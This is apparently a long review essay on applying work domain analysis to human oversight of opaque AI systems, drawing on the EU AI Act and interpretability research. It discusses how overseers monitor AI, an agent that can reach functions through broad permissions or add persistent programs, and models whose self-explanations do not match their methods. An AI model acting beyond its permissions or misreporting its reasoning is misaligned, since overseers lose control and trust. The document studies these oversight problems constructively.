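# Work domain analysis and the human oversight of opaque AI systems

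## Work domain analysis, opaque AI and what an overseer does

Work domain analysis is a method from human-factors engineering for describing the system people act on, independently of any particular task, event or person. The analyst records the system's purpose, the functions it has to perform, its equipment, and the limits these place on action. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, developed the method's main tool, the abstraction hierarchy, for process plants and factories, then tried it on hospitals and libraries. Others have since applied it to aircraft, military command centres and computer networks. In all of these, somebody knows how the equipment works. Nobody understands a large machine-learning model well enough to explain or predict everything it will do. Yet from late 2027 European law will require people to oversee many such models in use, and it isn't obvious that a method that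 relies on knowing how things work can help them.

### Five levels, one house

Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, explained the method using an ordinary home as a teaching example rather than a full analysis. They were writing for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, where demand for the method exceeded the supply of people who knew how to do it. The table gives Rasmussen's labels for the five levels, the plainer labels that Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan preferred, and some of their entries for the house as a whole.

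| Level | Plainer label | Entries for a home |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Functional purposes | Shelter, well-being, compliance with residential laws |
| Abstract function | Values and priority measures | Income above expenses by a set sum each week, chores under a set number of hours, low risk of intrusion |
| Generalised function | Purpose-related functions | Meals, rest, recreation, housework |
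| Physical function | Object-related processes | What the things in the house can and cannot do: store, heat, clean |
| Physical form | Physical objects | The rooms, their layout, their contents and materials |

Each of the five levels describes the whole house in different terms, so moving down the table does not add detail. At any level, an analyst can add detail by describing the kitchen or the dishwasher instead of the whole house.

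Means-ends links join neighbouring levels. The link upward from an item shows why it is there, and the link downward shows how it is achieved. One reason a home provides meals is that cooking at home keeps spending below income, which in turn serves well-being, which in this analysis includes prosperity. The home can provide meals because something in it can heat food, and one level further down that is a stove, an oven or a microwave. If the starting point is heating food instead, meals are the reason for it and the stove is the means.

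The links between levels are many-to-many, which makes real decisions difficult. Three appliances can produce dinner, and in 2005 one telephone line could carry either a call or an internet connection. Cooking saves money but takes time. Effects also run in both directions. A broken dishwasher affects the levels above it by increasing the hours that chores take, while a decision to save $100 a week instead of $50 affects the levels below it, including whether anyone eats out.

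### A map instead of directions

These links connect things rather than actions. A furnace and a fireplace are both means of keeping warm, whereas going down to the basement and lighting a fire is a task. The difference is like that between a road map and turn-by-turn directions. Directions are quicker to follow, but they stop working if a bridge on the route closes. The map still shows the other roads.

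In task analysis, the usual alternative to work domain analysis, an analyst watches people work and writes directions based on what they do. An analyst observing a household this way would learn that the family comes in by the front door, but might never see someone forget the keys and climb through a window. Work domain analysis records where the walls, doors and windows are (Naikar and colleagues also list the chimney), so it covers that case in advance.

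The forgotten keys are an everyday example of the problem the method was designed for. In heavily automated plants, computers handle the routine running and people deal with the rest, which is mostly what the designers failed to foresee. There is no procedure for these situations, so the workers have to improvise. They can do that safely if they know the constraints of the work domain, which set the limits on improvisation and stay the same whatever has just happened.

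Constraints also help with prediction. Suppose a household earns $500 a week, spends $450 and wants to spend no more than it earns. Its members will probably decide against a hobby that costs $100 a week, although nothing physical prevents them from taking it up. Rasmussen and his co-authors called constraints like this one intentional, because they rest on rules, values and conventions, and called those that rest on laws of nature causal. Intentional constraints are a weaker basis for prediction because people sometimes break them.

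Evidence that operators think in these terms comes from studies that recorded workers thinking aloud and placed each remark at its position in the hierarchy. Workers took different routes through the hierarchy even on the same task, and it accommodated every route. These studies show that the hierarchy can represent people's reasoning, but the case that it improves their reasoning rests on other studies, which compared displays built from such an analysis with conventional ones.

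### The leak that no procedure foresaw

A water tank gives the simplest causal case. Water flows in at 10 litres a second and out at 7. Since water does not vanish, the content *V* should change at the rate

d*V*/d*t* = inflow − outflow = 10 − 7 = 3 litres a second.

The operator checks the gauge and finds the content rising by only 1 litre a second. The tank is leaking 2 litres a second, so after a minute 120 litres are missing. Nobody wrote a procedure for this leak, and quite possibly no alarm will sound, because the level is rising and within its limits. Each of the three readings looks normal on its own, but they are inconsistent with one another.

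Such a relation, which holds whenever the system works properly, is an invariant. In a physical plant, analysts put invariants such as the balances of mass and energy at the level of abstract function. But a faulty flow meter would produce the same gap of 2, so the balance shows only that something is wrong and by how much. The operator still has to follow the links down to the pipes and instruments to find the cause.

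Ecological interface design turns relations like this into displays. In a conventional control room each sensor has its own indicator, and the operator has to think of doing the subtraction and then do it mentally. An ecological display shows the relation directly. A designer might draw a tank with the inflow as a bar along the top and the outflow as a bar along the bottom, and join the ends of the two bars with a line. The line stands upright when the flows match and leans further the faster the level ought to change. If the line leans but the water level barely changes, the operator can see the leak without calculating anything. The approach aims to let people use their eyes, which are quick, wherever possible, and to support the slower reasoning that remains. It works only if someone already knows the relation to be drawn, a requirement that is easy to overlook with a water tank.

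### Three sources of opacity

That knowledge is often missing for machine-learning models. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system opaque when neither its users nor its developers can reliably see how it gets from a particular input to its output. This includes large language models and anything else built on neural networks, but not hand-written symbolic programs or some small learned models, which a person can still read.

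People complain of "black boxes" in quite different situations, though, and the sociologist's question of who is in the dark, and why, matters for the remedy. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separated three sources of opacity:

- **Secrecy.** A company or a state keeps the workings to itself. Disclosure would cure this.
- **Lack of expertise.** The workings are open to inspection, but the person inspecting them can't read code or follow the mathematics. Training would help, or hiring someone who can.
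- **Learned structure.** The opacity comes from the way machine learning works and from the scale at which it becomes useful. Training sets the numbers inside the model, in quantities that no one can go through, and nobody ever decided what each number was for.

Learned structure is the hard case for work domain analysis because developers can publish every parameter, hire all the experts they need and still be unable to interpret the system they built. Secrecy and lack of expertise also hinder oversight, but in those cases somebody could in principle write the analysis.

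Wood and Rebera argue that a system is opaque in practice if a person could follow any one step but never get through all of them, and opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it at all. They place virtually every model trained on a large dataset in both groups. "In principle" looks too strong, because one of their grounds is that the relevant mathematics or natural laws may not be known yet, which is a fact about the current state of research. The distinction makes little difference to an overseer, since developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version, and an explanation would then come too late.

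### What an overseer does

In 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl to discuss human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the framework paper that followed, gives a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

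"Deliberate" means that an organisation has given named people the job and trained them for it. "Intervene" covers correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone senior, and having the system retrained or redesigned. Several people may share the work. In the paper's hospital example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans and gives a probability, and emergency clinicians or radiologists read the scans with its help. A senior radiologist audits their decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Besides the model, these two oversee the clinicians, the hospital's protocols and its imaging software, which the paper collectively calls the task layer.

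Gaube and colleagues distinguish three degrees of success in oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because the overseer has to notice a wrong output while the system carries on as usual. In synergy, the overseer overrides the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, ideally until person and machine together do better than either would alone. All three can fail, and Gaube and colleagues' worst case is an overseer who is responsible for preventing harm without any real power to prevent it.

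The seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, lists what an effective overseer needs: epistemic access (a good enough view of what is going on), causal power over the system, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Work domain analysis bears almost entirely on epistemic access. A better view of the situation does not give an overseer the authority to stop a system or the time to look at it.

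### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns part of this into law for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. They must be free to disregard or reverse the output and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

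The phrase about unexpected performance comes close to the problem Rasmussen built his hierarchy to address. But the Act does not prescribe how an interface should bring unexpected performance to anyone's notice. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who gave the legal talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, pointed out that it specifies little about technical design. The provider has to work out suitable measures, and the deployer has to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

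These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were running late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the Annex I group, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* describes as high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

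### Which system, and what gain

Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose opaque vision system flags a person as a threat. The officer on duty looks at the footage, sees that the person has no weapon, and takes no further action. The officer doesn't know why the model erred and doesn't need to, because the footage shows the scene it misjudged. If the same model were in a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, out of radio range, seeing the scene would not help, because nobody could act in time.

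The operator of the water tank needs to understand the same thing they control, but with an opaque AI system the two may be different. An analyst could describe the model, the part of the world it acts on, or both, and specialists disagree over whether the AI belongs inside the work domain or is one of the actors working on it. This raises two questions. Which system should the analyst describe? And does an overseer who has the analysis, or a display built from it, catch errors or intervene better than the same overseer would without it?

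## Is the AI part of the work domain or an actor in it?

Suppose the family in the example house buys a thermostat, which starts and stops the furnace automatically. An analyst updating the hierarchy has to decide where the thermostat belongs in it. It is a physical object, so it could join the dishwasher at the bottom level. But it also does a job that a family member used to do, and a work domain analysis leaves out whoever does the jobs.

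Whether an analyst treats an AI system as part of the work domain or as an actor in it determines what the overseer sees. For a thermostat, either choice will do. An analyst who treats the AI as an actor gives the overseer a model of whatever the AI acts on, such as patients, roads or a market, but not of how the AI works. An analyst who treats it as part of the work domain must also describe how it works, and may not know. Others have tried to combine the two approaches.

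### Leaving the AI out

The argument for leaving the AI out of the work domain starts with the order of the analysis. Work domain analysis is the first of five phases in cognitive work analysis, a framework that Rasmussen, Kim Vicente and others developed. Analysts don't distinguish between people and machines until the fourth phase.

| Phase | What the analyst asks | People and machines distinguished? |
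|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | What is the system for, and what limits action in it? | No |
| Control task analysis | What needs doing in situations that recur? | No |
| Strategies analysis | In what ways could it be done? | No |
| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | Who could do it? | Yes |
| Worker competencies analysis | What abilities would they need? | Yes |

Naikar, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, defend leaving the division of labour between people and AI until later in the analysis. If an analyst writes at the outset that the machine proposes and a person approves, every later step takes that division for granted. Deciding later keeps other divisions open. For example, people under time pressure tend to choose an option they recognise from experience because working through the alternatives takes too long. An analyst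 who recorded only what people do would leave out the slower method, although a machine might have time for it.

Their hypothetical example is ambulance dispatch. Two calls come in, one for a broken leg and one for a heart attack. The machine sends the nearest crew with first-aid training to the broken leg and the nearest crew able to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation to the heart attack. A dispatcher on a quiet shift sees that the first-aid crew is closer to the heart attack and sends both crews there. On another call, a driver finds the road blocked and cuts across a golf course, and the machine works out a new route from the ambulance's new position. Control passes between machine, dispatcher and driver in ways nobody planned, so a model that specified who makes each decision would be out of date within minutes. The purposes and resources that limit their choices stay much the same.

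The evidence that work moves around like this comes from field studies of human teams, which Naikar and Elix (2016) collected in *Integrated System Design*. On aircraft carriers, junior personnel make critical decisions without approval when time is short, whatever the formal chain of command. In operating theatres, an anaesthetist may help the scrub nurse if the circulating nurse is busy. Naikar and Elix concluded that designers should not fix a few schemes for dividing work between people and machines, because such schemes cover only the events somebody foresaw. They recommend finding out which demands the automation could handle alongside people in any situation. Extrapolating from human teams to machines is reasonable, but an anaesthetist knows what the scrub nurse is trying to do, and a machine may not. Naikar, Brady and colleagues concede that nobody has yet demonstrated the framework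 on a human-AI system that reorganises itself in this way, and that more work is needed on how it should account for the properties of "intelligent" machines.

The position of Naikar, Brady and colleagues fits poorly with the kind of oversight that Article 14 describes, because they doubt that complex settings can rely on people who simply monitor a machine and step in when something goes wrong. Chess and Go grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was brilliant or a blunder, so a person whose job is to approve or veto outputs may have no basis for doing either. Leaving the machine alone is no better, because the same kinds of system also make things up. Naikar, Brady and colleagues want people and machines to work on the problem together. They cite a study of military transport scheduling in which the machine's options were usually obsolete, partly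 because the commander's priorities had changed. When planners could adjust the parameters and add their own options, they considered a wider range than they might have alone. That is a gain, but it doesn't show that they caught more of the machine's errors.

### What the thermostat hides

How far can an overseer get with a model that leaves the automation out? Say the furnace gives 10 kilowatts, and the house loses a quarter of a kilowatt for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. At 20 degrees inside and 0 outside the loss is

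0.25 × (20 − 0) = 5 kilowatts,

so the thermostat runs the furnace half the time. Then someone leaves a window open and the loss doubles to 10 kilowatts. The thermostat runs the furnace continuously, and the hall still reads 20 degrees. Because the thermostat is doing its job, the temperature gives no sign that anything is wrong. A display of heat in against heat out would reveal the open window at once, and its designer wouldn't need to know anything about thermostats.

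A lamp directly below the thermostat causes a different problem. It warms the sensor to 20 degrees while the bedrooms are at 15, so the furnace stays off. The model of the house shows that the house needs heat and that the furnace could supply it. It also includes the fireplace, so the family can get warm. But it doesn't show why the furnace is off, and until the family finds out, they will have to keep lighting fires.

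One way to narrow that gap is to make the automation work from the same description as the person. *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, first separates the automation from the work domain and then proposes a representation of the domain's constraints that the person and the automation can share. The idea is that a system would look less complex if both worked from the same limits on control. This is practical for a hand-written controller, because the engineer decides what it responds to, but an opaque model could receive the same constraints as input and still respond to something else.

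### Giving the automation its own hierarchy

Rasmussen included automation in the work domain. In his examples, such as a washing machine with its pumps and valves, he treated it as one more set of components at the two lowest levels. Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007), in *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, observed that published analyses had not explored how to represent automated components, even though people's difficulties with automation were well documented. They tried to represent them, using a camera as their example.

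*Modeling Automation With Cognitive Work Analysis to Support Human-Automation Coordination* (Li and Burns, 2017) describes a digital single-lens reflex camera using two hierarchies with links between their levels. One covers the parts under control, and the other covers the automatic systems that move those parts and set the exposure. A photographer working by hand acts on the lens and shutter. In automatic mode the photographer acts on the automation, which acts on those parts, so the automation has become part of what the photographer controls.

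Whether an AI system belongs in a work domain model depends on the work being studied. The model leaves out actors, but only those doing that work. If the work is dispatching ambulances, the dispatch software is one of the actors and is left out. If the work is supervising the dispatch software, the software is what the supervisor acts on, so the model can include it. Analysts who disagree about where the AI belongs may have different work in mind.

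Mazaeva and Bisantz also modelled the camera with a decision ladder, the more usual way to represent automation. A decision ladder is a template of the steps between noticing a signal and acting on it, along with the shortcuts that experts take. Their ladder showed how automatic actions interleave with the photographer's, while the hierarchies showed which components the automation uses and how these support its functions and purposes. Mazaeva and Bisantz judged that operators need the information in the hierarchies and that an analysis of control tasks alone would not normally produce it. They compared two kinds of model, so their evidence shows that the second hierarchy adds information, but not whether it would help photographers take better pictures.

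In the house, a second hierarchy, this one for the thermostat, would explain the problem with the lamp. The thermostat's purpose is to hold a chosen temperature. It does this by comparing the set point with a reading from a sensor, which hangs in the hall above a lamp. Anyone who follows these links down the hierarchy will find the fault, because every part of a thermostat is there for a reason its designer could state. The same is true of a camera. A large trained model has no designer who could explain every part this way, and whether researchers can fill in the levels by looking inside it is a separate question.

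### One map with the work divided on it

Li and Burns wanted to show what the automation does in automated financial trading without building a second hierarchy. They first drew a hierarchy of trading without automation. At the top are two purposes, to make as much profitable revenue as possible and to stay within the law and the limits of the market. The second level contains principles such as supply and demand, the balance of gains and losses, and ethics. The third contains buying, selling, getting market information and planning strategy, and the fourth contains orders, accounts and exchanges. The bottom level contains details such as prices, costs and times. Li and Burns then shaded every function that the automation performs and left the trader's functions unshaded.

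The shading differed between two trading systems. In basket trading, an algorithm draws up a list of orders a few times a day and the trader decides whether to submit them. The top two levels belonged entirely to the trader, and the trader and the algorithm divided the lower levels. In trend-following trading, an algorithm buys when two market indicators reach set values. It sends ten orders of between 400 and 800 shares each, so one signal can buy up to 8,000 shares before the trader notices. This algorithm took over the profit purpose and the balancing of gains and losses, while law and ethics stayed with the trader. The trader can stop the algorithm at any time but can't change its criterion while it runs.

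Both systems have the same hierarchy, so comparing them shows what a trader gives up by switching from one to the other. The loss becomes apparent in an emergency, such as when buyers and sellers suddenly disappear from the market. The trader then has to diagnose the problem and also find out whether the exchange has already processed an order the algorithm placed. The shading suggests what to display. For instance, the trader's holdings depend on prices, but the algorithm handles the prices, so Li and Burns propose showing the trader how it does so.

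They do not claim that shading is better than a second hierarchy. In their view, a second hierarchy that models the automation suits cases where operators have to diagnose or repair the automation, and where designers have already settled how much to automate. Shading suits cases where the division of work varies. By that test, the clinician reading a scan in the hospital example could manage with a model of the patient and a note of what the AI tool has done. The safety officer, who watches for declines in the tool's accuracy, would also need a model of the tool.

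The trading study has some weaknesses. Finance is secretive and the researchers had little chance to observe professional traders, so they relied on published descriptions and on staff traders at one software company. For simplicity, they assigned each function entirely to either the human or the automation, which rules out the shared work that Naikar, Brady and colleagues expect to be normal. Both of their algorithms follow rules that people wrote. Li and Burns mention that a machine-learning algorithm might create its own options, but they did not try to shade one.

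Shading can also show which functions a thermostat takes over. An ordinary one takes over running the furnace, a function in the middle of the hierarchy. One that chooses the temperature itself, to save money while people are out, takes over part of the trade-off between comfort and spending, one level higher.

### Who answers for the repair schedule

That upward move is the main concern of Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026), in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*. They think discussion of "responsible AI" focuses too much on how developers design a system, and that the more pressing need is to predict who will be responsible for the outcomes when an organisation uses it. They argue that the AI system can't be responsible, so the organisation has to build human oversight into the arrangement of people and equipment around it, so that people have meaningful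 control.

In their case study, people work in a team with an AI agent that schedules road maintenance. They found that the AI operates at levels such as physical function and generalised function, above the level of physical form, where a tool in someone's hands would operate. From there it influences the abstract function level, which contains the system's values. Strictly, an actor has no place at any level of a hierarchy, so the finding is probably best understood, like the shading in the trading study, as a record of which functions the AI performs.

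A schedule can favour one value over another. Suppose a road authority has one repair crew and two bad roads. A rural road carries 500 vehicles a day and its potholes damage 1 in 100 of them, or 5 a day. A ring road carries 20,000 and damages 1 in 1,000, or 20 a day. A scheduler that minimises total damage sends the crew to the ring road. One that puts the worst risk to any single driver first sends it to the rural road, where each driver runs ten times the risk. Both schedules are feasible and use the same crew and machinery. By choosing between them, the AI ranks two values, quite possibly without anyone at the authority knowing.

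Baber and colleagues conclude that introducing the AI means redesigning the system, because the AI creates new work for people. Existing roles may grow. For example, the people who manage road traffic might also have to cover maintenance scheduling. Or the organisation may need additional roles, such as a highway engineer who works with the AI system and confirms its schedule. Either way, the new duties can require more coordination with everyone else. Even if the AI does the scheduling, people may still have to check the schedule and agree on it.

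Some of this was already in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Waterson, Baber and colleagues, 2025), which used cognitive work analysis to find where responsibility for the consequences of actions might lie. The paper argues that, besides dividing up functions, the analyst has to find the decision points, where an agent has a choice of action, and the points where responsibility arises. In the example of the two bad roads, the choice of where to send the crew is a decision point, and the AI makes that choice. A person has to be responsible for the damaged cars on the other road, but nobody may be if the authority doesn't name someone.

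Whether confirming a schedule gives an engineer meaningful control depends on what the engineer can see. With only a list of dates, the engineer can check that no crew is in two places at once and that the diversions don't conflict. To question the ranking of values, the engineer needs the 5 and the 20, and the difference in risk per driver. These figures come from a model of the roads, not of the AI, so this part of the job looks feasible even with an opaque scheduler. But if the schedule is odd in a way the figures don't explain, the engineer faces the grandmasters' difficulty and has to guess whether the AI has found something or made a mistake. Baber and colleagues offer the new roles as possibilities they identified in their analysis, and a single case can't establish how well an engineer would perform in one.

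### An agent that picks its own subtasks

Suppose the road authority now asks a language-model agent, which can use software tools and chooses its own steps, to plan next month's repairs. The agent reads the inspection reports, decides that it needs traffic counts, queries a database for them, writes a short program to rank the roads, and emails a contractor to ask which crews are free. It may take different steps the following month.

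Li and Burns could shade their hierarchy because their algorithms kept to a fixed division of work. An agent that picks its own subtasks would need new shading for every run, and the overseer would get it only after the run. It works better to ask who could perform each function, as Naikar, Brady and colleagues do. The analyst goes through the hierarchy of the roads and marks every function that the agent's tools and passwords allow it to perform, whether or not it has ever done so. For example, an agent with write access to the system that controls lane closures can close a lane. The analyst doesn't need to know how the model works, which is also the attraction of modelling an agent's environment more generally. The exercise is less useful when the agent's permissions are broad. An agent that can run any command on the authority's network can reach nearly every function, and a hierarchy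 with everything shaded gives the overseer little idea where to look.

There is an equally good case for treating the agent as equipment, since the overseer acts on it by rewriting its instruction, withdrawing a tool or stopping it. The top and bottom of its hierarchy are easy to write. The top holds the purpose given in the instruction, and the bottom holds the model's files, the server, the tools and the log. For the thermostat, the line in between was "compare the reading with the set point". Nobody can write the equivalent line for the agent, which would have to name the functions that turn inspection reports into a plan. The overseer can read the program and see that it ranks roads by total damage, but not why the agent chose that measure. The agent may give a reason if asked, but that reason is another output to check.

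Unlike a thermostat, the agent can add equipment to the work domain it acts in. If it saves the program and sets it to run every month, the authority has a new piece of equipment that clearly belongs in the hierarchy of the road system. An analysis finished before the agent started would not include the program, so somebody has to keep the lower levels up to date while the agent is running.

For an overseer in this position, the best compromise is probably to keep the agent out of the hierarchy of the roads, shade the parts it can reach, and give it a small hierarchy of its own with the middle levels left blank. The engineer could then test the agent's plan against the traffic and damage figures, and would know that no explanation was available for the rest. Filling in the blank levels would require evidence from inside the trained model.

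## Can an abstraction hierarchy describe the inside of a trained model?

The blank levels in the road agent's hierarchy are the ones an overseer would most like to read, because they connect what the agent is for with what it runs on. There is a simple argument that they have to stay blank:

1. An abstraction hierarchy needs known functions at its middle levels.
2. In an engineered plant, analysts get these functions from design documents, the laws of physics and people who know the plant.
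3. In a trained network, people know only the top and the bottom. The top holds the intended use and the training objective, which is the score that training tries to improve. The bottom holds the weights, which are the numbers that training sets, and the hardware.
4. So analysts can't fill in the middle from the sources they use for a plant.

The need for known functions is hard to dispute. Someone who knew that a plant makes orange juice and had a list of its pipes, but had never heard of pumping or heating, couldn't say what a cold pipe meant. The rest of the argument is weaker because it rules out the sources that work for a plant without showing that no others could replace them. It also depends on the assumption that nobody has found any functions inside a trained network, and researchers have started to find some.

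### Nobody designed the human body either

Human-factors researchers have drawn abstraction hierarchies of the human body, even though it has no design documents. Most of these are for anaesthesia and intensive care, where clinicians control a patient's condition minute by minute. The top level is the body's purpose, which is to keep its internal conditions steady. The second level describes balances, such as the oxygen the blood delivers against the oxygen the tissues use. The three levels below that are circulation and breathing, what the heart and lungs can do, and the anatomy.

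Physiologists filled in the middle levels by measurement and experiment, sometimes before they could see the parts. A resting heart pumps about 5 litres of blood a minute, or 7,200 litres a day. The body holds only about 5 litres and could not make that much in a day, so the same blood must circulate. William Harvey argued along these lines in 1628, some thirty years before anyone saw the capillaries that carry blood from the arteries to the veins.

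The balances also give clinicians something to watch. The oxygen a body uses each minute equals the blood flow multiplied by the difference in oxygen content between the blood going out to the tissues and the blood coming back:

5 litres × (200 − 150) millilitres per litre = 250 millilitres a minute.

If the flow halves and the tissues still use 250 millilitres of oxygen, the difference in oxygen content between arterial and venous blood must double, so the returning blood carries only 100 millilitres per litre. A clinician who sees that figure knows that delivery has fallen relative to demand, even before knowing why.

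So a hierarchy doesn't need a designer. But physiologists have advantages that people who study trained models mostly lack, such as the balances. Exact relations hold inside a network too. For example, the probabilities a language model gives to all possible next words always add up to 1, whether its answer is right or wrong. The oxygen balance is useful because a change in one of its terms matters for the patient, and researchers have no established counterpart inside a language model.

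Bodies are also alike, so what physiologists learn about one person's kidneys holds for nearly everyone's and will still hold next year. There is little evidence that findings about one model carry over to others in this way. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) describes a search for matching components in different models. The search was deliberately narrow because it aimed to find out whether such matching was feasible at all. It covered one simple kind of component, in models with the same architecture and training data that differed only in size or in the random starting point of training. It is much harder to know whether a finding would hold for another company's model or for the same company's next release.

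### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's internals, what algorithm it has learned. Researchers study the network's activations, the numbers it computes for each input using fixed weights. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something, such as the language of a passage. Researchers usually assume that a feature is a direction, meaning a weighted sum over many neurons, so one neuron can contribute to many features. A circuit is a connected part of the network that accounts for some behaviour.

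*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with an imaginary network that recognises rectangles. Some of its parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part checks that there are four right angles. The parts are connected by means-ends links, since the network uses the edge detectors to find right angles.

Researchers have also traced circuits in real language models. Wang and colleagues found the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben were in the shop, and Ben gave the bag to". Arriving at the answer, "Ann", requires keeping track of who has already done something.

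A circuit of this kind explains how a network does one task, so it is more like a set of directions than a map. Circuits for many behaviours would be valuable, but they would reveal little about behaviours nobody had thought to trace.

### The swap test

A circuit may reproduce a behaviour without working the way a researcher describes, so researchers test their descriptions by intervening on the network. Causal abstraction formalises this test.

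An algorithm for the Ann and Ben sentences could have a single internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name. Suppose a researcher believes that a certain group of activations in the network holds this variable. She runs the network on the sentence in which Ben gives the bag. Partway through, she replaces those activations with the ones the network computes for a sentence in which the first person named is the giver. The same change to the algorithm's variable makes the algorithm answer "Ben". Her hypothesis passes the test if the network also answers "Ben", even though that is the wrong answer to the original sentence. Researchers report the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

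For the general definition, let τ be a map that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω turn an intervention *i* on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention,

τ(network after *i*) = algorithm after ω(*i*).

This equation doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out a stricter version, which requires each variable to have its own block of the network. A hierarchy needs the stricter version because part of its purpose is to link each function to the parts that carry it out.

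### A shared store inside a language model

A finding that applies across tasks would be more useful for a hierarchy than another circuit, and Anthropic published one in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of Anthropic's Claude models, chiefly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the chance of each word the model might produce, at that point or later in the text. Averaging this effect over a thousand prompts gives each word a direction at each layer, and a researcher can list the words whose directions are most active at any moment.

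The lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence about an old painting while calculating 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones.

For a Spanish passage, they then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as that language's word for hello, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages. Routine writing evidently uses the fact of which language the passage is in directly, while reporting and reasoning draw on a small shared store that Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space.

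Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He reports this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He also explains why training might produce such a store. A name can appear in a text before the question about it, so when the network processes "Michael Jordan" it retrieves basketball, Chicago and much else straight away, and later steps use whichever facts are relevant.

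An analyst could enter this in the middle of a hierarchy as "keep a few concepts available for any later step", with the directions in the middle layers as the means and multi-step reasoning as the end. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active directions at each position in the text, and the results support the link from this function up to multi-step reasoning. Scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed, but the strongest version of the removal reduced scores on multi-step inference from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

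The J-space entry would cover at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, but that figure understates the J-space's influence. In one experiment, the J-space part of a concept made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in how the model represented it. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the rest of the representation was swapped.

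But the rest of the network does the routine work, and Gurnee and colleagues do not show that it divides into modules with definite jobs. Even the J-space has no neurons of its own, as observed by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the work. Interpretability researchers can identify it only by a list of directions, not by pointing to a separate part as a surgeon can point to the heart. Gurnee and colleagues also can't say in advance which tasks will use the J-space, and they cannot interpret some of what the lens shows.

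An analyst also can't learn the missing functions by asking the model, as one would by asking a plant's operators. Dehaene and colleagues cite an earlier finding by the same Anthropic group that a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with the method it used.

### Two ways to wire a staircase light

A staircase light usually has a switch at each end, and the lamp is on when exactly one of them is up. Logicians call this function XOR, for "exclusive or". Call the switches *a* and *b*, and write 1 for up or on. There are at least two ways to compute whether the lamp should be on:

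- (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*): at least one switch is up, but not both.
- (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*): only the first switch is up, or only the second is.

| *a* | *b* | At least one up | Both up | Only *a* up | Only *b* up | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

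Both methods put the lamp in the same state in every row, so nobody can tell which is in use by watching the lamp. An analyst would write two hierarchies with the same purpose at the top, the same switches at the bottom and different functions in between. The difference matters when a part fails. If the part that detects "both up" fails, the lamp stays on when both switches are up. If the part that detects "only *a* up" fails, the lamp stays off when only *a* is up. An overseer using the wrong hierarchy to trace either fault would look for a part that doesn't exist.

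Méloux and colleagues tested whether looking inside a network settles how to explain it, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then explained it in two ways.

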